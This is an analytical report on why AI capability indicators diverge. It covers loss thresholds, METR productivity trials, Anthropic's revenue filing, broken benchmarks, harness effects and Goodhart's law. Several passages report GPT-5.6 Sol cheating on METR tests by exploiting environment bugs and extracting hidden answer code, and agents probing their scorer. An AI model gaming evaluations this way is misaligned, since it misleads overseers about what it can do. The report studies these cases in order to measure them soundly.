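Despite this critique, all-or-nothing scoring can be the right way for a warning system to measure danger, because a 50-step cyberattack that fails at step 49 may achieve nothing. In that case, the jump in what an attacker can do is real, even though its cause is gradual. A score near zero also doesn't mean the danger is low. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole attack works only about 0.5 percent of the time, but an attacker who can make 200 independent attempts has a 64 percent chance that at least one works.

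### Thresholds in the loss

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss on six emergent tasks fell while the scores stayed flat. But they thought all-or-nothing scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, partly because some occurred on classification tasks that don't require a chain of steps.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this by training more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved copies of the three main models about every 43 billion tokens of training and tested each copy on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got nearly the same scores, whatever their size and however long they had trained.

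On eight of the 12 sets, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, and English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematics word problems), every model scored no better than random guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores began to rise.

Du and colleagues found the same flat stretch and the same bend when they rescored the two exam sets by the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can rise by any amount. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, did improve before the threshold, but this doesn't show that the models had learned any answers. With four options, a model that puts 70 percent on a random option and 10 percent on each of the others has an average Brier score of 1.02. If it instead guesses by giving every option 25 percent, its score improves to 0.75. Schaeffer and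 colleagues had used the Brier score to remove jumps in the results of Google's LaMDA models, so some of that smoothness might also come from less confident guessing.

The 2.2 threshold applies only to these models. Loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 may mean something quite different for another company's model. Du and colleagues found the threshold by looking back at finished runs, and they don't claim that lower losses will bring further thresholds.

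### Practice and cancellation

A threshold that remains under continuous metrics may still reflect preparation for a test more than knowledge. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examine what happens when developers use their knowledge of a test's task during training, for example by including many multiple-choice questions. This is legitimate, unlike training on the test questions themselves, but it makes models with different amounts of practice hard to compare. When the researchers gave every model the same task-related practice before testing, newer models followed the same scaling law as older ones, MMLU scores began to rise at a much smaller scale, and most instances of emergence vanished, including some that the choice of metric couldn't explain.

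Du and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so unequal practice can't explain their threshold. The models might still have learned some answers before they could handle the format. But scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, rose from the start, which counts against this explanation. Du and colleagues think the four test sets where scores rose late were simply harder.

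*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) offers another explanation for a flat stretch. It groups questions by difficulty and finds that, as models grew, performance on hard questions got worse and later recovered, while performance on easy questions improved, dipped, and then improved steadily. These opposite changes can compensate for each other within a single benchmark. If scores on easy questions rise from 40 to 50 percent while scores on an equal number of hard ones fall from 20 to 10 percent, the average stays at 30 percent.

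These results suggest that scoring and lack of practice create much of the sharpness. Better metrics have not solved the separate problem of predicting task performance. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Lourie and colleagues that as few as 39 percent of tasks scale reliably, and concludes that careful metrics reduce the irregularity without removing it. Performance on some tasks gets worse with scale. The paper also reports that models with equal loss have equal capabilities only if their pretraining data are the same. Comparing different companies' models by loss therefore reveals little about their relative capabilities.

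Forecasts work better under controlled conditions. In that setting, accuracy often follows a simple power law in training compute, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). But pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from post-training, which can change task scores a lot.

The loss during post-training is not a reliable indicator of a model's capability. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, explains that the loss can be exactly zero because all of a model's attempts at each problem earned the same reward, which leaves nothing to learn from. In the runs it describes, reward and loss also lagged behind the model's capability by roughly 50 to 100 training steps.

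### Two metrics, opposite policies

Two metrics can also diverge because they express the same improvement on different scales. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compares developers who spend exponentially more on training each year with developers on a small fixed budget. Both groups benefit from better chips and algorithms, but the bigger spenders' effective compute grows faster.

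The paper proves that the small developers eventually catch up on any metric with an upper limit, such as a percentage score. They also catch up on loss, because it has a lower limit. On a metric without a limit, the gap closes only if the metric grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is itself extremely slow. The time horizon appears to grow much faster than that.

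The 50-step arithmetic shows how the same models can produce both results. If every step must succeed, the number of steps in the longest task a model completes half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step.

| | Small developer's error per step | Leader's error per step | Gap in error | Small developer's horizon | Leader's horizon | Gap in horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
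| Today | 2% | 1% | 1 point | 34 steps | 69 steps | 35 steps |
| Later | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3 points | 173 steps | 693 steps | 520 steps |

A government that looks at the error rate would conclude that the leaders' advantage is disappearing. It would expect chip export controls only to delay a rival, and its rules on dangerous skills would have to cover many developers. A government that looks at the horizon would expect chip controls to work for a long time and power to concentrate in a few companies.

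Fogelson and colleagues recommend choosing the metric according to the harm. If the danger is that a model can guide a novice through making a weapon, the metric should show whether the model has reached a fixed level of capability, which many developers will probably reach in time. If the danger grows with the number of targets an attacker can hit, the leading developers may keep their advantage. These are long-run results, and a gap that eventually closes may widen for years first.

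A divergence alarm based on the raw gap between loss and time horizon would therefore go off even if the underlying trend had not changed. A better baseline is the task score predicted from the success rate per step. A model that succeeds at 95 percent of steps would be expected to score about 8 percent on 50-step tasks. A score of 40 percent would suggest that something had changed, perhaps that the model had learned to notice and repair its own mistakes.

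### Getting earlier notice

The gap between loss and task scores is therefore a constant feature of language models, which makes it a poor alarm. It gives developers a reason to keep testing for dangerous skills even when the loss follows its expected trend, but they can't use it to predict which skill will come next.

Measuring the parts of a dangerous task gives more notice. In the 50-step example, an evaluator who scores each step can see success rise from 80 to 90 to 95 percent while the full task still looks nearly impossible. If time horizons double every four months, as METR has estimated, the error per step halves in the same time, and the full score would go from 0.5 to 28 percent in about eight months. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error through pretraining alone takes about 90 times more compute, so at the usual growth in compute and efficiency, two halvings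 would take more than two and a half years rather than eight months.

Evaluators can also sample many answers to each question to measure very low success rates. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this approach "infinite resolution evaluation". *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes another method, in which evaluators fine-tune smaller models on the task so that the skill appears at a smaller scale, then extrapolate to the larger model. This could give a warning before the developer trains the larger model. All these methods work only if someone has thought of the skill beforehand.

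A fairly small experiment could settle part of the dispute. Researchers could take copies of a model saved before its loss reached the threshold, train them briefly on the test's format using unrelated questions, and test them again. If the copies now score above chance, they already had the knowledge and the ordinary test failed to detect it. If they still score at chance, the threshold is more likely to reflect a real change in what the model can do.

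Forecasts made in advance can test whether anyone can predict such changes in time. Before a large training run, a developer could use its smaller models to predict the new model's success per step and on full tasks, including dangerous ones, and give the predictions to an outside evaluator. If the per-step forecasts held up over several generations, abrupt gains on full tasks would mostly follow arithmetically from gains per step. Repeated failures of the per-step forecasts, after the same amount of forecasting practice, would be strong evidence that some skills arrive without warning.

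## Benchmark gains against productivity and revenue

The most often cited gap in AI data is between benchmark scores, which climb every year, and economic results, which often don't. Sceptics conclude that the scores exaggerate what AI can do, while others expect the economy to catch up. The best evidence comes from software development, where developers adopted AI early and their tools record most of what they produce.

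### METR's trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, of about two hours each, in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. They listed their tasks in advance, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

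Tasks took the developers 19 percent longer with AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39 and 38 percent, respectively.

Becker and colleagues found several likely causes of the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also slowed down more on tasks they knew well, where they needed less help. The result may therefore not apply to small new projects or unfamiliar code.

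METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. It published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

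Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR's main concern is that the trial left out some developers and tasks. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

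Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 15 percent of the total time, but if the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound and very weak evidence of the size of the effect. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

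Surveys avoid the problem of withheld tasks, but METR (2026) warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately, as the first trial had shown. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of another approach, in which everyone does the same task with a randomly assigned AI model. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compares two models on one task, so it doesn't measure how much either helps relative to working without AI.

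### From code to finished software

Company records cover far more work than these trials but lack random assignment. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 to double output within a year. The measure was pull requests, bundles of code changes that a developer submits for review before they are added to the product.

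Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues attribute a factor of 1.46 to AI. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14 and 18 percent, and the larger was not statistically significant. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

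The median pull request nearly doubled in size, so the developers didn't reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of pull requests grew twice as fast as the number of reviewers. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The revert rate stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, though this rate misses slower damage.

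More code doesn't necessarily mean more software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of code changes), worked on 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately. However, total use of new apps in their first three months, judged from ratings and downloads, did not rise in any of the four marketplaces.

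Other studies show a similar pattern. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States but has raised code contributions by only 3.6 percent. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes research by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, who found a 30 percent increase in code but no statistically significant increase in finished software. Average review time rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days.

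### Revenue

AI companies' sales have grown much faster than their customers' output. The companies often quote an unaudited run rate, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI's chief financial officer put its run rate at over $20 billion for 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. Axios reported nearly $70 billion in September 2026, citing unnamed sources. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

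Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports firmer numbers from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's filing for a public share sale. US rules require the annual accounts in such a filing to be audited, but half-year figures normally are not.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Compared with a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
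| 2023 | $41 million | |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4× |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 11.9× |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | 14× |

The best ECI score rose by 17 points in the thirteen months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to its usual 15 points a year. Anthropic's revenue growth sped up while this public capability index kept its pace. However, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating earnings was 37 percent in McKinsey's 2026 survey, no higher than the year before. That share can stay flat even if the effects grow, because a company counts once whether AI raises its earnings by 1 percent or 20 percent. Changes in a survey's questions can also create or hide a trend.

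Revenue could outpace capability in the same year that customers' earnings lag behind capability, so a divergence alarm has to specify which economic indicator it uses.

Revenue can lag capability for several reasons. Customers need time to test a model, approve it and build it into their work. A developer may have too few chips to serve everyone, or may keep its best model for internal use. And if the price of a given capability falls by 90%, customers have to use ten times as much of it for revenue to stay the same.

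Revenue can also grow faster than productivity, because AI companies mostly charge for use rather than results. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on the coding tool Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer per month. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold, so the tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. Anthropic would have recorded that spending as revenue whether or not the extra code was worth the money.

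Revenue growth may also come from a few buyers. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900, but many of these may be old customers who crossed the $100,000 line rather than new adopters. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much.

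Revenue growth can also change quickly. Kahawatungu gives second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion, which leaves $4.73 billion for the first quarter, so revenue more than doubled from one quarter to the next. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) finds that growth slowed in the third quarter but expects it to have picked up again in the fourth. An alarm rule based on a single quarter's growth could easily have switched on in the summer and off in the autumn.

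Net profit would be an even worse indicator. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion on that revenue for the first half of 2026. About $72 billion of the loss was an accounting charge, which arose because Anthropic's rising value increased what it owed on notes that investors can convert into shares. Its operating loss, which excludes that charge, fell to $0.69 billion from $2.14 billion a year earlier.

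### What each explanation predicts

People who accept that benchmark scores have risen faster than productivity still disagree about why. Under each explanation, the gap should change differently from here, and the data from 2025 and 2026 provide a partial test.

Adoption takes time. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that heavy spending on computers had barely shown up in productivity statistics. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later described a productivity J-curve, in which a new technology first lowers measured productivity and then raises it. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the work around AI. Measured output falls to 90 units because the redesign doesn't count as output. If the 100 workers together then make 130 units a year, productivity is 30% higher than when they started.

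If this account is right, gains should grow with experience. He et al. found that output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and that the effect reached 51 percent after three months and 99 percent after nine. But the models improved over the same months, and the study couldn't separate the two causes. When the researchers tested for a jump in August 2025, a month with no new model, they found one as large as those for actual releases. In METR's first trial, developers showed no clear improvement during their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. The share of companies reporting an effect on earnings hasn't grown, which is consistent with a long lag, but so would almost any disappointing figure be unless someone says in advance when the lag should end.

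**The models are unreliable.** Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand, while instructing an AI and checking its answer takes 20 minutes. If the answer is wrong, the developer still has to do the whole task by hand.

expected time = 20 + (1 − success rate) × 60

| AI's success rate | Expected time | Compared with working by hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23% | 66 minutes | 10% slower |
| 46% | 52 minutes | 13% faster |
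| 90% | 26 minutes | 57% faster |

AI slows people down until it succeeds on a third of tasks, and above that rate it saves them time. If unreliability causes the gap, people should get faster as models improve, even if they don't reorganise their work. AI slowed METR's returning developers at first and later probably sped them up, which fits this prediction, but selection effects and a wide confidence interval weaken the comparison.

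Other measurements show the same pattern. The first two success rates in the table come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates that agents completed 23 percent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46 percent in October. In July 2026, METR reported on agents trying to shorten the training time of a small language model that people had already optimised heavily. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. However, the best agents were more cost-effective than people only up to about $3,000 of spending, which is roughly what people would spend to get a 1 percent improvement.

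**Benchmarks miss real work.** This explanation implies the gap should persist as scores rise, because models are improving at the wrong things. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports it. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, although two of them had the highest ECI scores of any models. Becker and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in 2025, when agents often got the core of a task right but left out documentation and tests. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run its models for users. But success rates on OpenAI's own tasks are rising, which counts against the strong version of this explanation. Benchmarks seem to exaggerate how useful models are, but their rising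 scores have correctly indicated that models are getting more useful.

**Other steps hold the work back.** If people who review, test and release code can't keep up, gains should shrink at each later step and work should pile up in front of the reviewers. Demirer and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Chen and Stratton all found one or both of these patterns, which makes this the best-supported explanation for software. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified two-step version of their model is:

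finished output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the amount of code that AI helps produce, and H is people's capacity to review and release it, both relative to a starting value of 1.

| Code (A) | Human capacity (H) | Finished output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |

Going from 2.8 to 10 times as much code adds almost nothing to finished output, but then doubling review capacity doubles it. The gap should therefore stay wide until someone removes the review bottleneck, then close abruptly. The company in He and colleagues' study partly removed it by handing review to AI. A similar change may have begun in open-source AI research, where *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. That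 difference disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few very active developers. Where people do review AI-written code less often, part of the gain in output comes from the reduced checking.

### When the gap looks reassuring

The main mistake is to conclude from a wide gap that a sudden change is unlikely. Unreliable models and slow reviewers can both keep productivity flat for a long time while the conditions for a jump build up. Someone reassured by METR's first trial in July 2025 would have had little time to reconsider. By October 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. The two results concern different people and different work, so they don't measure the same gap closing, but the earlier result would have been a poor forecast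 for AI research.

Experts were surprised too. thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Infobae reports that METR saw no major bottleneck to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, although METR had changed its mind several times and had little confidence in that conclusion.

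Economic indicators can also miss dangers that don't depend on wide adoption. Sales figures don't reflect models that a company uses only in its own research, and a model that can break into well-defended computers is dangerous even if few businesses have found a use for it.

A more useful alarm would respond to how fast the gap is closing. An evaluator could repeat METR's fixed-task test with each new model, add a group that works without AI, and measure the time from first instruction to approved result. Counting the hours people spend on review would show whether faster results came from better models or from less checking.

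## Gaps produced by the measurement

A gap between two AI indicators can open because the models changed, or because someone changed a test, a scoring rule or a survey question. Critics of divergence alarms think changes in measurement are by far the more common cause. Benchmarks last only a few years and their operators keep correcting them, while real breaks in the relationship between capability and compute should be rare.

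Suppose an observer tracks 20 pairs of indicators. In any year, each pair has a 10 percent chance of a gap caused by measurement and a 1 percent chance of a real one. On average, the observer would see two false gaps every year and one real gap every five years, so only about one gap in eleven would be real. Nobody seems to have counted actual gaps this way, but recent benchmark records contain many examples that support the critics.

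### Faulty test questions

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from the histories of open-source Python projects. A model reads a bug description and writes a fix, which has to pass tests that the model can't see. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. An observer who compared these scores with training compute might have concluded that extra compute no longer improved coding skill much.

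OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) offers a different explanation. Software engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests required a function name that the problem description didn't mention, and others checked for features it left out. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score about 84 percent, and the best models were already close to that.

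Leaked answers raised scores, so the same benchmark could overstate progress as well as understate it. OpenAI tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could recite the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score rose in six months.

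OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and scores on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, because an audit suggested that about 30 percent of those problems were broken too. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24 percent of the problems were unsolvable.

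If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after catching some models copying solutions from the projects' histories.

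Correcting a test can also create a false jump. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 the institute corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the set. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. In the hardest tier, the changes affected 19 of the original 50 problems. If every error had made a correct answer count as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62 percent on the old version of that tier and 100 percent on the new one. A composite that mixed the two versions would also jump, but only in proportion to the benchmark's weight.

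### Different test software

A model takes a test through a harness, the software that presents each task, carries out the model's actions and controls what it can remember. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, show how much the harness can affect a score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra from the same day. The model scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, which preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter.

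OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the higher score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people then compared that score with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved with the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had published the same comparison. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent. On an S-shaped curve like the ECI's, with a slope of 1, Astra's lead is already large when both models use the same harness, at 3.0 units, and comparing across harnesses triples it to 9.4.

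A harness can also hide progress. Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but did badly at puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of this gap to memory. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and discarded the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

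OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher scores, but it correctly points out that its products use these settings. The adapter score is the right one for judging what a model can do at its best. Measuring a trend requires the same harness throughout, and a composite that used adapter scores for only one developer would exaggerate that developer's lead.

### How to score cheating

METR (2026) had trouble scoring its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness.

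The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts. The last column below compares each result with a simple trend that starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February and doubles every four months. That trend predicts about 24 hours for late June.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon at 50% | 95% confidence interval | Position against trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
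| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 4 months behind |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 6 months ahead |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given | At least 14 months ahead |

METR did not consider any of these results robust. Someone who compared capability with compute could have reported either a slowdown or a leap from the same test runs. Cheating on one test would move a broad composite only slightly, but a model that cheats on one benchmark may well cheat on others.

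### Too few long tasks

A ceiling usually hides a gap on a benchmark with a percentage score. METR's time horizon has no fixed maximum, so the estimate becomes unstable instead. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only five of which had measured human completion times. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

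Near the ceiling, an improvement can lower the result. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an experiment in which the analyst changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the success rate, and a few failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve. The flatter curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task length, where few tasks constrain it.

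A handful of tasks can also shift the result. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15 percent of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. If the horizon doubles every four months, the drop equals about three months of progress. The problem is not new. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025.

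Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Because the new tasks require more judgement, a model's horizon could differ between the old and new suites even if both are accurate.

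A ceiling affects a single series more than a composite like the ECI, which can keep rising as long as some of its benchmarks are hard enough.

### Revisions and reworded questions

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted those curves. The old method penalised steep slopes, which tended to raise the time horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, so growth looked faster than it was. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, or a little over a month of progress at the same doubling time. Anyone who compared a value from before the correction with one from after it would have seen a false slowdown.

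Revisions affect composites directly. Epoch AI's half-point revision of GPT-4o's ECI score, for example, raised OpenAI's slowest baseline for the five-times rule by a fifth.

Changing a survey question can also create a gap between indicators. In late 2025, the US Census Bureau widened its regular question to businesses about AI from use in producing goods or services to use in any business function. Suppose 10 firms in 100 use AI in production and 7 others use it only for marketing or bookkeeping. The reported share would rise from 10 to 17 percent even if no firm changed what it does. That would look like a surge in adoption relative to productivity, and it would raise any composite that included adoption. The new wording could also hide a real change in the same months, unless the bureau asked some firms both versions.

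### Which design suffers more

Composites have all these faults too, but usually dilute them. If an error adds 30 points to one of ten equally weighted benchmarks, their average rises by only 3 points, but the gap between the faulty benchmark and any of the others changes by the full 30. A rule that any one indicator can trigger might then raise an alarm, while a k-of-n vote would count the error as one crossing.

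Comparing a whole composite with compute also dilutes measurement error, but the gap is still more sensitive to it than the composite alone. In an ordinary year, by Ho and colleagues' figures, the capability score rises by 0.57, of which 0.30 remains after subtracting the effect of compute. A measurement error of 0.1 is 18 percent of the rise but a third of the remainder. Errors in the compute estimate also affect the gap but not the composite. The critics are therefore right that measurement errors do more harm to divergence alarms than to composite ones.

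But gaps are also a good way to find faults in the tests. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose 6 points in six months, while scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose 57 in eight, although both test coding. Averaging the two would have hidden a difference that should have made people inspect the tests. A gap between two measures of the same skill justifies auditing them even when it is weak evidence about the models.

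### Checking a gap

Before treating a gap as real, an observer could run four checks:

1. Keep the questions, harness and scoring rule the same, and retest an older model. If the old model's score has moved by more than the usual variation between runs, the test has probably changed.
2. Measure the same skill with a different test, preferably from another organisation.
3. Look for the gap at another developer. A real advance may appear at only one company at first, so its absence elsewhere is weak evidence against it.
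4. Recalculate both indicators from the latest data and under other reasonable assumptions. Epoch AI did this in its study of whether progress had accelerated. It prepared each series in four ways, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress, and its main conclusions held in all four.

The second check works only if both tests measure the same thing. Naam argues that the length of the research tasks AI can complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. But METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can grade them, and METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier ones. Models may therefore be improving unevenly, and both measurements could be right. The gap is also compatible with fast progress on real work, since OpenAI estimates that success on its four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35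 percent between March and October.

These checks take time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and another developer may not release a comparable model for months. An observer who suspects a serious danger might reasonably take precautions that require little effort after the first check instead of waiting for the rest.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 270-hour horizon is a good test of the procedure. Under the scoring rule that METR applies to other models, the horizon falls to 11.3 hours and the apparent leap disappears. The upper end of the confidence interval is 40 hours, so the model could still be about three months ahead of the trend, but not fourteen months.

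METR also looked at other benchmark scores and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, though OpenAI had supplied the scores, so the check was not fully independent. Evidence from another developer supports this conclusion. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview when cheating counts as failure. Changing other assumptions would be unlikely to restore the leap, because most of the alternatives METR tried in March lowered the strongest models' horizons.

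The 270 hours were therefore almost certainly an artefact of scoring. But the cheating was real, and deleting those runs as bad data would have discarded a warning about the model's behaviour. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack of the following month and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test's scorer worked.

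## What happens when an indicator triggers regulation

Most of the false gaps described so far came from honest mistakes, such as a badly written test question or an error in a formula. A legal threshold gives developers a reason to create such gaps on purpose. The stakes are already high in the European Union. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

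### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of his law is about a single measure that becomes a target, but the original also covers relations between measures. It therefore applies to divergence alarms, which use a past relation as their baseline. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which the link between a measure and the goal behind it can break.

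Regressional Goodhart can occur without dishonesty. An imperfect measure equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest scores also favors large positive errors. A coach who chose basketball players by height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), would get a tall team but probably not the best one. Public AI leaderboards have the same weakness. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants each had a random error of about 10 points, the highest-scoring one would be rated about 20 points too high on average. Meta also tuned its public entry, which distorted the score further.

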